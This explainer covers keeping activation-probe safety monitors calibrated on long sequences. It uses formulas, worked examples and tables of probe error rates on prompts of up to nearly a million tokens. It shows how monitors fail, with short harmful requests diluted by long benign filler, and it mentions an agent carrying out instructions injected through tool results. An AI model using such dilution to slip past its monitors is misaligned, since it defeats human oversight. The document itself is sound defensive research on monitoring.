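# Keeping Activation Probes Calibrated on Long Sequences: Normalization and Threshold Recalibration

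## What is an activation probe, and when does its false-alarm rate shift along a sequence?

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input and scores the text for some property, such as whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. When the score passes a threshold, the monitoring system raises an alarm. Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study the layers of a neural network. Safety teams now use probes as monitors, largely because they add little computation to what the model already does. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues found that probes on a 70-billion-parameter model performed about as well as medium-sized language models acting as monitors, with roughly a millionth of the compute.

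Developers already run probes on live traffic. Google DeepMind added probes to its Gemini models to detect cyber misuse, drawing on experiments in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI added activation classifiers for sensitive domains to its GPT-5.6 models. In October 2026, it also described a four-layer monitoring system for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, probes do the first screening, and OpenAI accepts some false alarms from them to miss fewer problems.

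Accepting some false alarms works only if their number stays predictable. Operators often choose the threshold on short inputs, but activations late in a long sequence can have different statistics. The same threshold then produces more or fewer false alarms late in the sequence than early in it.

### The vector a probe takes as input

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A token's position is its index, counted from the start of the sequence. Most current language models are transformers, which keep a vector for each token, typically a few thousand numbers long, called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this vector as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds the output of an attention block, which gathers information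 from the current and earlier positions, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. "Activation" here means the residual-stream vector h at one layer and one token.

Before each block, a modern transformer rescales the activation. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the vector's own coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned gain γ and offset β to each coordinate:

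LN(h) = γ ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / sd(h) + β

RMSNorm, the LayerNorm variant used in Llama 2 and many other models, skips the mean subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both operations use the coordinates of a single vector, with no average over texts and no information about what is typical at a given position.

The block works on a rescaled copy of the running sum, which itself stays unnormalized. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) notes this and adds that the sum's length as a vector grows with depth as the layers' updates accumulate. This matters because many probes, including those of McKenzie and colleagues, take the activation from before the layer norm. If activation vectors become 20% longer late in a sequence, the probe's input includes that change, but the layer norm removes it from the next block's input.

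The architecture doesn't force activations at different positions to follow the same distribution. Attention can draw on ten vectors at the tenth token and ten thousand at the ten-thousandth. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) identified two ways that absolute position enters even models whose position encoding carries only relative distances.

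### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A linear probe computes

s = w · h + b

where w is a vector of weights, one for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b so that examples with the target behaviour score high and the others low. Many probes pass s through a sigmoid function to get a number between 0 and 1. Since the sigmoid preserves order, a threshold on that number is equivalent to a threshold on s.

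A probe scores each token separately, so a monitor that judges whole sequences also needs an aggregation rule to combine the token scores into one. McKenzie and colleagues compared the mean, the maximum, the last token's score, two kinds of weighted average, and the maximum of a rolling mean.

The system raises an alarm when s exceeds a threshold τ. A run is one complete monitored sequence, such as a long conversation or an agent's whole trajectory, and a benign run is one without the target behaviour. Three rates describe how well the alarm works on runs.

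- The per-check false-alarm rate is the chance that one check of a benign run raises an alarm.
- The per-run false-alarm rate is the chance that a benign run raises at least one alarm. It can be far higher: Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that 5% per check becomes 40% over ten independent checks.
- The detection rate is the share of cases with the target behaviour that raise an alarm.

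The usual way to set the threshold τ is to start from a false-alarm budget α. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) defines τ as the (1 − α) quantile of the scores on benign calibration examples. With a budget of 1% and a thousand benign scores, about ten scores lie above τ. A stricter budget raises τ, so the probe misses more cases. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe of McKenzie and colleagues detected 43% of high-stakes conversations.

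A threshold set at a quantile of scores on one set of texts may give a different false-alarm rate on others. Tehabsim and colleagues set a linear probe's threshold for 5% false alarms on 200 curated instructions, then applied it to prompts from real users. Across four models and two collections of user prompts, the false-alarm rate was between 12% and 26%. The rate can also fall. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a linear score exceeded its threshold on 10% of activations from general text, 3.8% from number-heavy answers, and 12.7% from chat instructions. These comparisons vary the kind of text, but scores can also shift with position in the sequence, which changes within every run.

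### Why good ranking does not fix the false-alarm rate

Researchers often summarize a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao writes this as the probability that a random example with the target behaviour scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counted as half, so it does not depend on a choice of threshold.

A probe can rank examples equally well at every position while its false-alarm rate changes with position. Suppose every score, benign or otherwise, is larger by the same amount at late positions. The late scores keep their order, so AUROC is the same among late examples as among early ones, but a larger share of benign scores exceeds a fixed τ. Any other strictly increasing transformation of the scores also preserves AUROC and can change the false-alarm rate.

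A monitor that ranks cases well can still miss many of them at a given alarm threshold. Gao monitored an agent whose tool results contained injected instructions, and tried to predict whether the agent would carry them out. One activation monitor reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for at most 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 test cases in which the agent carried out the instructions.

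Sometimes a probe no longer reliably scores positive examples above negative ones, and then no choice of threshold helps. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes on single questions to detect missing information and applied them unchanged to multi-turn conversations. At the middle and late layers, where these probes had been strongest, AUROC fell to between 0.20 and 0.55 in three of four models (0.5 is chance). The direction that separated the two classes in conversations lay 57 to 81 degrees away from the directions that had worked on single questions. Typos cause a similar but milder problem. In *Latent Undertow* (2026), a combination of common typos lowered a probe's detection rate by 12 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate, and a new threshold alone did not recover the loss. Anyone whose probe performs badly on long inputs has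 to find out whether the threshold is in the wrong place or the weight vector no longer separates the classes, because a fix for the first problem doesn't help with the second.

### The mean and variance of the benign score

For a linear probe, the shift along a sequence has a simple form. Let h_t be the activation at position t of a randomly drawn benign text. Write μ_t for its mean, the positional mean, and Σ_t for its covariance matrix, whose entries record how each pair of coordinates varies together. (*Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) uses the same kind of average to separate a positional component from the rest of the activation.) Because the score is linear in h_t, its mean is

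E[s_t] = w · μ_t + b

The constant b drops out of the variance:

Var[s_t] = E[(w · (h_t − μ_t))²] = wᵀ E[(h_t − μ_t)(h_t − μ_t)ᵀ] w = wᵀΣ_t w

If the benign scores at position t follow a normal distribution, these two numbers settle the per-check false-alarm rate:

FPR_t = 1 − Φ( (τ − w · μ_t − b) / √(wᵀΣ_t w) )

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, and the fraction inside it is the number of standard deviations between the threshold and the benign mean. The false-alarm rate stays constant along the sequence if and only if this number stays constant.

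Activations have thousands of coordinates, but the probe's average score at position t depends only on their mean along w, and the score's variance, wᵀΣ_t w, depends only on their spread along w. If w has length 1, moving the positional mean 10 units at right angles to w leaves the average score unchanged, while moving it half a unit along w raises the average score by 0.5. A plot of activations drifting with position is therefore no evidence that a particular probe's scores will drift. Two probes on the same layer, one for deception and one for cyber misuse, can respond quite differently to the same change. Drift along w also affects aggregated scores. The expected mean score of a benign run is b plus the average of w · μ_t over the run's positions, so it varies with run length unless that average is the same for runs of every length.

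Real scores may not be normally distributed, so a correction that equalizes their mean and variance at every position can still leave the false-alarm rate uneven. A 1% false-alarm rate depends on the far tail of the distribution, which the mean and variance constrain only loosely. With a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, the rate is 1% for a normal distribution, but by the one-sided Chebyshev inequality it can be almost 16% for other distributions with the same mean and variance.

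### A worked example

Suppose benign scores early in a sequence follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-alarm rate of 1%. Late in the sequence, each score is 1.2 times what it would have been early on, plus 0.5, so the benign scores have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.2. The threshold is now (2.33 − 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.525 standard deviations above the mean, which raises the false-alarm rate to about 6.4%.

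To track detection as well, we assume that the early scores of examples with the target behaviour have mean 3 and standard deviation 1, and that they change in the same way as the scores of examples without it. The table shows the results of using the fixed threshold of 2.33 under each change separately, both together, and a shift in the opposite direction.

| Change to the scores | Benign mean | Benign standard deviation | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
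|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (early positions) | 0 | 1 | 1.0% | 75% |
| Add 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.4% | 88% |
| Multiply by 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 2.6% | 86% |
| Multiply by 1.2, add 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 6.4% | 93% |
| Multiply by 0.8, subtract 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.02% | 30% |

The AUROC is 0.983 in every row. Pooling equal numbers of early and late examples, with the late scores multiplied by 1.2 and then raised by 0.5, lowers it only to 0.977, so a developer who tracked only AUROC would hardly notice a sixfold rise in false alarms. The failure in the last row is arguably more dangerous, because the probe fires so rarely that nobody complains, while it misses 70% of what it should catch.

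Raising the late threshold to 1.2 × 2.33 + 0.5 = 3.30 brings the false-alarm rate back to 1% and the detection rate back to 75%, so the higher detection rate at late positions does not mean the probe is better there. Tehabsim and colleagues saw the same tradeoff on real data. When they reset their linear probe's threshold on user traffic, its average detection rate on the model Vicuna fell from 77% to 40%.

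Growth in the activations' norm can produce both changes in the example. Suppose b = −2.5 and every activation's norm grows by 20% while its direction stays the same. Since w · h = s − b, the new score is 1.2 (w · h) + b = 1.2s − 0.2b = 1.2s + 0.5. The factor of 1.2 increases the spread, and the mean also shifts because b does not grow with the activations.

### The remedies, and why long agent runs are the hard case

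That special case suggests layer-norm-aware probing, which applies the model's own normalization to the activation before the probe scores it, cancelling changes in the activation vector's overall length. Whitening applies a linear transformation, estimated on a reference sample, that gives the activations zero mean, unit variance and no correlation between coordinates. Standardization at each position subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both estimated separately for that position or band of positions. Threshold recalibration keeps the scores unchanged and resets the threshold τ using a calibration set of held-out long runs. Conformal calibration is a form of recalibration that picks τ by rank among the calibration scores. This bounds the error rate for any score distribution, provided the calibration and deployed runs are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together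 would not change their joint distribution.

Agent runs test all of these harder than ordinary chat does, because every step appends a thought, an action and the tool's reply to the sequence, so the position keeps increasing. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analyses 2,518 such runs, which average 28 steps on a software-repair benchmark and 33 on a command-line benchmark. The longest reach 200. Probes are often developed on much shorter sequences. Kramár and colleagues kept long inputs out of both training and threshold selection for most of their probes, because training on them multiplied the cost by 22. They then tested on benign prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

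Longer sequences also add checks, mostly at positions that a calibration set of short sequences doesn't cover. Long benign runs are slow to collect, and each counts as only one independent example for setting a per-run threshold, even if it contains several hundred thousand tokens.

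## How do residual-stream statistics change with position?

A probe's false-alarm rate drifts when the mean or the spread of benign activations along its weight vector changes with position. Researchers have measured the mean at each position on texts of a few hundred to a few thousand tokens. They know less about the spread, and very little about either at the lengths of agent runs.

### Splitting an activation into parts

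Take C texts of T tokens each, and let h_{c,t} be the activation at position t of text c. In *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, Jiajun Song and Yiqiao Zhong split it into four parts:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

- μ is the global mean, the average over all texts and positions.
- pos_t is the positional offset: the average at position t over all texts, minus μ.
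- ctx_c is the average over all positions of text c, minus μ. It mostly reflects the text's topic.
- resid_{c,t} is what remains, including information about the particular token.

The positional mean μ_t is therefore μ + pos_t, and the last two terms are a remainder that depends on context. This remainder averages to zero over the texts at each position, so a linear probe's average score changes with position only because w · pos_t does.

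One estimates the offsets by running the model on many texts, storing the activations at one layer and averaging them at each position. With C independent texts, the standard error of w · pos_t is roughly the standard deviation of the score divided by √C, so 6,400 texts give an error of about 1/80 of a standard deviation. The covariance Σ_t has to be estimated separately. The averages isolate the effect of position only if the texts have the same mix of content at every position. If every text opens with the same system prompt, the early offsets reflect that prompt as well as the position.

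### Positional means on short texts

Song and Zhong applied this to GPT-2, BLOOM, BERT and Llama 2, using texts of up to 512 tokens with the first token removed. In each model, the offsets trace a smooth curve as position increases, often a spiral, in a subspace of roughly ten dimensions. They measured the size of the offsets by dividing their largest singular value by that of the activations with the global mean subtracted. On web text, this ratio averaged 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2, which adds a learned vector for each position to its input. It averaged 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2, both of which encode position inside attention. Llama 2's ratio also varied with the type of text, from 0.07 on Wikipedia articles to 0.21 on code.

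The low values for Llama 2 are only partly reassuring, because a ratio of largest singular values describes the dominant directions of the activations, and a probe's weight vector may point elsewhere. Position and topic also overlap more in Llama 2 than in GPT-2. The average cosine similarity between positional offsets and text averages was about 0.05 in GPT-2 and between 0.19 and 0.32 in Llama 2, compared with about 0.1 for random vectors. A probe that picks up on topic could therefore also pick up some position.

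Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, tracked the mean activation at each position across layers, averaging over 32,000 texts. They used variants of the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama that they had trained further with a context window of 2,048 tokens. After the first layer, only about the first four positions had distinctive means. By the seventh, distinctive means had spread to all positions.

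### How the causal mask lets position in

At position i, an attention head computes a logit ℓ_ij for every position j up to i and converts the logits into weights that sum to 1:

a_ij = exp(ℓ_ij) / Σ_{k≤i} exp(ℓ_ik)

The causal mask stops a token from attending to later ones, so the denominator for the token at position i has only i + 1 terms, counting positions from 0. Rotary position embedding (RoPE), used in Llama and many other models, rotates the vectors that attention compares so that the encoding adds only information about the distance i − j. Even if the logits depended only on this distance, so that ℓ_ij = f(i − j), the denominator would be exp f(0) + … + exp f(i), which still changes with i. Ruscio and colleagues identify this dependence on i as one of the two routes by which absolute position enters such models.

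How long the effect lasts depends on f. If the logit falls by 0.1 per token of distance, the denominator reaches 99% of its limit after 46 tokens. If the logit is constant, every weight equals 1/(i + 1) and keeps shrinking as the sequence grows.

Dong and colleagues show that with equal weights in the first layer, the average attention output is the same at every position even though the denominator changes, because averaging more values with the same mean does not change the mean. The average output does change when a head weights some tokens more heavily than others, since a longer sequence is more likely to contain the heavily weighted tokens.

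To see how large this effect can be, suppose each token carries a random number v from a standard normal distribution, and a head uses v as both the attention logit and the value it averages. The output at the first position is v, so its mean is 0. The mean rises to 0.36 at the second position and about 0.97 at the hundredth, and it approaches 1 in the limit. Dong and colleagues simulated a similar head on 10,000 sequences of 2,048 tokens, with and without RoPE, and got the same shape, with a fast rise over the initial positions followed by a plateau.

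### The first token as an anchor

The first token can attend only to itself, so its activation at every layer depends only on which token it is. Many models always put the same beginning-of-sequence marker there. Ruscio and colleagues ran eight prompts through Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B and found that this activation did not vary between prompts at any layer they measured. In Llama, its norm rises from 1.1 at the embedding to 594 by layer 5, stays there through layer 20, and drops to 248 at the last layer. The norm of 594 is about 14 times the typical norm at later positions.

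*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces such vectors to a few early feed-forward blocks, which strongly amplify any input that points in a particular direction. The large vector persists because the residual stream is a running sum. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that in Qwen3-4B, which has no beginning-of-sequence marker, the vector has nearly the same length and direction across inputs once it appears.

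Other positions attend heavily to this vector. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. Much of it goes to the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites a model with 15 billion parameters that put 46.7% of its attention on the first token. Each later activation therefore receives a nearly constant vector, scaled by that position's weight on the first token. If the average weight falls from 0.5 to 0.3 between two positions, the mean activation shifts by 0.2 times that vector.

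Dong and colleagues tested how strongly later positions depend on the anchor by deleting parts of the first few tokens from the attention computation of Llama-3-8B. Deleting only their positional offsets reduced the cosine similarity between the old and new positional means of later tokens to 0.21, while the same deletion at positions 32 to 256 left it above 0.999. But deleting the first tokens' offsets also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 6.7 to above 1,000, so some of the change may come from general damage to the model. Deleting the first tokens' whole positional means did less damage, raising perplexity to 17 and reducing the similarity to 0.75.

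The large norm is confined to the start of the sequence, but it distorts any statistic that pools all positions. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) measured the norm's standard deviation as a percentage of its mean in seven models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 140% over all prompt tokens, 8% over last prompt tokens and 12.5% over generated tokens. Variation between texts levelled off after the first few positions in the Llama and Qwen models. Gemma-2-9B was far less regular, with 53% variation at the last prompt token. Most of the instruction-tuned models had a nearly constant average norm across generated positions, which suggests that growth in vector length is not a major source of late drift there. However, w · pos_t can still change through changes in direction, even if every vector keeps its length.

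The strength of the anchor also depends on the architecture. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports that at layer 7 of Gemma-3-12b, the norm at position 0 is 11 times the norm elsewhere. Gated attention lets a head reduce its output to almost nothing, so the head needs a sink less. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) found that the largest single coordinate was 17,536 in an ungated model, at the first token, and 378 in the gated version. Other designs give heads a learned sink parameter to absorb unused attention, but *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token can still receive substantial attention in DeepSeek-V4.

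### Why attention outputs vary less in long sequences

Attention also affects the spread, because an average over many tokens varies less from text to text than an average over few. *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization* (Li, Boduljak and Zhou, 2025) states a version of this for one coordinate of an attention output, given a fixed query and an input of N tokens. If the tokens are drawn independently from the same distribution over a finite vocabulary, and the value vectors, which attention averages, have mean zero, then the variance of that coordinate goes to zero as N grows.

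The output's variance vanishes as N grows because a finite vocabulary keeps the logits bounded, so no token's weight can exceed some constant divided by N. The output then averages over more and more independent terms, and the law of large numbers applies. The published proof has a gap because it bounds the output's mean square, which need not vanish when a head favours some tokens. In the example above, the output tends to 1. Averaging can therefore shift the mean while shrinking the variance.

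Real text violates the assumptions because words depend on the words before them. Li and colleagues therefore measured the standard deviation of one coordinate in the first-layer attention outputs of Llama-3.2-1B, using 100 sequences at each length. For random tokens with the position encoding switched off, the standard deviation fell roughly as N^−0.5, where N is the sequence length, so making the sequence 100 times longer divides it by about ten. With the encoding on, it still fell clearly for both random tokens and consecutive sentences from a real text.

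These are attention outputs, which make up only part of the residual stream that a probe usually reads. Suppose that at position 100, the attention output and everything else contribute equally and independently to the variance of a benign score. If the standard deviation of the attention part falls as N^−0.5 while the rest stays constant, the score's standard deviation is 29% lower by position 10,000. A threshold that gave 1% false alarms at position 100 would then give about 0.05%, provided the scores are normally distributed and their mean has not moved. Shrinking variance would therefore make a probe fire less often late in a run and miss more of what it should detect. It is unclear whether the residual stream of a large model behaves this way, because Li and colleagues measured only the first layer's attention.

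They also tested whether layer normalization removes the shift. Their test model had one layer and one attention head, with no residual connections, and they trained it on inputs of up to 16 items. One task was to retrieve the item with the largest value, and the other was to look up an entry in a dictionary. Without normalization, the mean across each output vector's coordinates shifted on longer inputs, and the variance across them fell. Layer normalization placed directly after attention kept both much steadier, even at a thousand times the training length. It also raised accuracy at 4,096 items from 44% to 49% on the retrieval task and from 39% to 44% on the lookup task.

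The variance of each coordinate across inputs kept falling as inputs got longer, with or without layer normalization. If long inputs all produce nearly the same vector, their normalized vectors are also nearly the same, and no rescaling based on a vector's own coordinates can restore the differences.

### How far into a sequence the effect reaches

The most detailed position-by-position measurements suggest that much of the effect occurs early in the sequence. Ruscio and colleagues first predicted attention logits from relative distance alone, with a free parameter for each distance. They then added the absolute positions of both tokens and measured how much more of the variance this explained. In Llama-3.2-3B, absolute position explained an extra 30% for queries at the first five positions, 8% at positions 5 to 11, 3% at positions 12 to 24, and 0.3% beyond position 200. Qwen-2.5-3B and Mistral-7B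 followed almost the same curve.

Probe scores may not behave like these logits, so the evidence doesn't justify ignoring the first 25 tokens and then disregarding position. Ruscio and colleagues used 256-token texts, with a separate test of up to 768 tokens on a smaller Llama model, and did not measure probe scores or any other downstream effect. A positional component that barely affects the logits could still move a score if it lies along w. In the TinyLlama variants, the positional means remained distinct across all 2,048 positions at the seventh layer. A standard deviation that falls as N^−0.5 also never levels off, although each halving takes four times as many tokens.

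### What happens beyond the trained window

Past the length on which a model was trained, the change can be abrupt. Dong and colleagues ran their TinyLlama variants on texts of 8,192 tokens, four times the trained window. In most variants the positional means changed rapidly after position 2,048 and no longer resembled any mean from inside the window. Two variants that restrict attention to a sliding window of recent tokens kept both their positional means and their perplexity stable. Larger models were not immune:

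| Model | Trained window | Perplexity at the window's length | Perplexity at twice that length | Similarity of positional means inside and beyond the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8,192 | 6.74 | above 1,000 | 0.30 |
| Yi-9B | 4,096 | 7.08 | 102.58 | 0.24 |

The attention sink fails at the same point. In Llama-3-8B, the attention-sink score fell from 0.47 inside the window to 0.005 in the last quarter of the doubled length. Later tokens no longer receive the constant vector they received throughout training, which would account for at least part of the jump in the means.

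Developers usually extend the window before using a model at such lengths, and extension has a different effect. Dong and colleagues doubled the window of a TinyLlama variant with dynamic NTK, a method that adjusts RoPE's rotation speeds without retraining. The positional means stretched, so that the mean at position 4,000 resembled the original mean near position 2,000, while perplexity stayed at 6.0. Positional means computed before an extension are therefore wrong for the extended model, even at positions that both versions can handle. This affects any remedy that subtracts them.

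### Separating position from content

Late tokens in an agent run differ from early ones in more than position. A run may open with instructions and end with error logs. Let A be the content typical of an early position s, and B the content typical of a late position t. The difference in mean activation is

E[h | B, t] − E[h | A, s] = (E[h | A, t] − E[h | A, s]) + (E[h | B, t] − E[h | A, t])

The first bracket is the change from moving the same content to a different position, and the second is the change from putting different content at the same position. Averages over ordinary runs give only their sum, so estimating the first bracket requires placing comparable excerpts at both positions.

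Random tokens are a crude way to separate the effect of position from that of content, since they have the same distribution at every position. Song and Zhong still found a smooth positional curve when they fed random tokens to BLOOM. In Llama, Ruscio and colleagues found about the same average dependence on absolute position for random tokens as for natural text. Position therefore has an effect of its own, at least over a few hundred tokens.

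*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found that a model may represent information as factual early in a conversation and as nonfactual later, or vice versa. The same happened with ethical and unethical content. These changes are more than a shift in the mean, and they depend on what the conversation is about, so a table of positional means would not capture them.

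Earlier content can affect activations even when the current tokens are identical. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) compared the same short test sequences early and late in contexts of 64 to 1,024 tokens. In the middle layers, activations for the late sequences varied along fewer dimensions and were more stretched along a single direction. A covariance matrix estimated from short contexts could therefore be wrong for long ones.

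*LongGuard* (2026) has the clearest control for length. It studied six guardrail models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, on inputs from 250 to 32,000 tokens. Lengthening the inputs with benign filler reduced the deciding token's attention to the unsafe passage by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1. In a control that repeated the unsafe material instead, attention to that material was higher at 32,000 tokens than at 250, so the filler caused the drop rather than length alone.

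### Measurements at tens of thousands of tokens

*LongGuard* studied sequences about as long as those in agent tasks, but it measured attention weights rather than the residual stream. A search of the research literature found no measurements of mean residual-stream activations by position at tens of thousands of tokens within a current model's trained context window.

| Source | What it measured | Longest input in tokens |
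|---|---|---|
| Song and Zhong | Positional means | 512 |
| Ruscio and colleagues | Position dependence of attention logits | 768 |
| Dong and colleagues | Positional means | 8,192 inside the trained window, 16,384 beyond it |
| *LongGuard* | Attention weights | 32,000 |

Rizwan and colleagues describe a similar gap for attention sinks, where published diagnostics stop at 128,000 tokens while models are advertised with context windows of a million. Their experiments don't fill this gap because they used models of about one million parameters, which they say can't be used to predict scores at frontier scale.

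The older results are even harder to extrapolate to newer architectures. Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window, uses no position encoding. In 69 of its 93 layers, a fixed-size recurrent state replaces softmax attention, so the argument about a growing denominator doesn't apply to those layers. The model also replaces the residual stream's running sum with a learned weighting over the outputs of earlier layers. Llama 2's positional means at 512 tokens are therefore a poor guide to a probe's output on such a model at token 500,000.

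## How do probes trained on short inputs fail on long ones?

Published measurements of average activations stop at about 16,000 tokens, but error rates have been reported for much longer inputs. When Kramár and colleagues took probes trained on short prompts and tested them on prompts of nearly a million tokens, two designs missed most attacks, and another flagged 82% of harmless prompts. Whether a probe missed attacks or flagged harmless prompts depended largely on its aggregation rule, the way it combines token scores.

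### A test at nearly a million tokens

The probes use activations from a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that ask for help with a cyberattack. The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks (all under 10,000 tokens), 1,206 ordinary benign prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. For each probe design, the researchers trained 100 copies from different random starting points and kept the one with the lowest validation loss.

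Each long prompt combined a short one with code from GitHub repositories. The benign set started with coding requests from user traffic. Gemini suggested related repositories, and their code was added before or after the request until the prompt nearly filled the context window. This gave 812 test prompts. The long attacks were built similarly, with the harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository. A 300-token request makes up about 0.03% of a 900,000-token prompt.

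To set each threshold τ, they minimized a weighted average of two error rates on short validation prompts:

(50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

One extra percentage point of false alarms counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks. None of the benign validation prompts involved coding, but all the benign test prompts, short and long, were coding requests. The long ones therefore differed from the validation prompts in subject as well as length.

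### Error rates by aggregation rule

The simplest probe averages a linear score over all tokens. A variant uses the same trained weights but takes the highest value of an exponential moving average, e_j = 0.5 s_j + 0.5 e_{j−1}, where s_j is the score of token j. The latest four tokens carry 94% of the weight in that average, so this is close to taking the maximum over single tokens.

The other probes first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a vector y_j. An attention probe then computes a weighted average with learned vectors q and v, and adds up the results of several such heads:

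Σ_j exp(q · y_j) (v · y_j) / Σ_j exp(q · y_j)

MultiMax replaces the weighted average with the highest value of v · y_j in each head. The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average within every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. Kramár and colleagues selected this probe for their further experiments.

| Probe | False alarms, short prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts |
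|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| Rolling window (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% |

The six probes look similar on short prompts, so a developer who tested only on short prompts would miss how they differ on long ones.

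Some of these percentages are based on few prompts. The selected probe's 1.23% is 10 false alarms out of 812 prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 2.3%, so its false-alarm rate may be barely higher than the 0.7% on short prompts. All but one of the miss rates on long attacks are multiples of 1/231, which suggests that most of the probes were tested on 231 attacks and that a 3.03% miss rate is seven misses.

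The 82% false alarm rate for the 20-head MultiMax probe is also an extreme case. A ten-head version raised false alarms on 7.76% of the long prompts, and probes that take a maximum varied a lot between random starting points. Because the 20-head probe flagged so many benign long prompts, the surrounding code alone would probably have triggered most of its alarms on harmful ones, so its miss rate of zero doesn't show that it detected the harmful requests.

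### How averaging hides a short passage

Suppose a prompt of N tokens contains a harmful passage of m tokens with an average score of a, and the other tokens have an average score of c. The mean over the whole prompt is

c + (m/N)(a − c)

With m = 100, a = 5, c = 0 and a threshold of 1, the mean in a 200-token prompt is 2.5, well above the threshold. It falls to 1 at 500 tokens and to 0.0006 at 900,000. Lowering the threshold would help only if the mean scores of benign prompts differed by less than 0.0006, which is implausible for real text.

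Averaging over many tokens also makes the scores of benign prompts more similar, which may be why the mean-pooled probe's false-alarm rate fell from 1.05% to 0.5%. But it also makes the probe more sensitive to drift, because if the scores of long benign prompts cluster tightly just below the threshold, a small rise in the average score puts nearly all of them above it.

An attention probe can avoid dilution if it gives the harmful tokens enough weight, but the required weight grows with length. If the attention logits q · y_j are higher by g on the harmful passage than elsewhere, the passage receives this share of the total weight:

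m exp(g) / (m exp(g) + N − m)

A 100-token passage gets half the weight in a 1,000-token prompt when the gap g is 2.2. At 900,000 tokens, the same gap gives the passage only 0.1% of the weight, and it would need a gap of 9.1 to get half. Training on short prompts does little to produce such a large gap. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that attention probes raise too many alarms on long contexts, but in their own results the probes raise no false alarms and miss 88% of attacks.

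In hallucination detection, mean pooling also falls further behind maximum pooling as outputs get longer. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) compared the two on answers of up to 256 and up to 1,024 tokens. For Mistral-Nemo, one of the models tested, the advantage of maximum pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points.

On short conversations, though, averaging can work better. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results with the mean and two weighted averages, probably because whether a conversation is high-stakes often depends on all of it. The average input length in their test sets ranged from 23 to 804 tokens. Even at these lengths, they found that harmless context could lower a score, for example when a request for a Barcelona itinerary came before a request for instructions on harassing people.

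Dilution also affects monitors that don't average token scores. Kramár and colleagues prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to classify the text, and it missed 11% of short attacks and 55% of long ones.

### How a maximum accumulates false alarms

The maximum of the token scores exceeds τ exactly when at least one token's score does. A probe that takes the maximum therefore checks every token against τ, and its false-alarm rate on whole prompts is a per-run rate, meaning the chance of at least one false alarm across all the checks in a prompt.

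Suppose a monitor makes n checks of a benign run, and each has probability p of a false alarm. A single check stays silent with probability 1 − p. If the checks are independent, all n stay silent with probability (1 − p)^n, so the per-run false-alarm rate is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5% and n = 10, this is 1 − 0.95^10 = 40.1%, the figure that Gao calculated.

Checks of the same run are rarely independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. Whatever the dependence, the chance of at least one alarm can't be smaller than the chance of an alarm at one particular check, or larger than the sum over all checks:

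p ≤ per-run false-alarm rate ≤ min(1, np)

In the example, the rate can range from 5%, if all ten checks raise alarms on the same runs, to 50%, if no run triggers more than one check. *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (2026) derives the formula for independent checks and the upper bound for multi-agent systems. It concludes that checking more steps increases detection mainly by allowing more false alarms, unless the extra steps provide new evidence.

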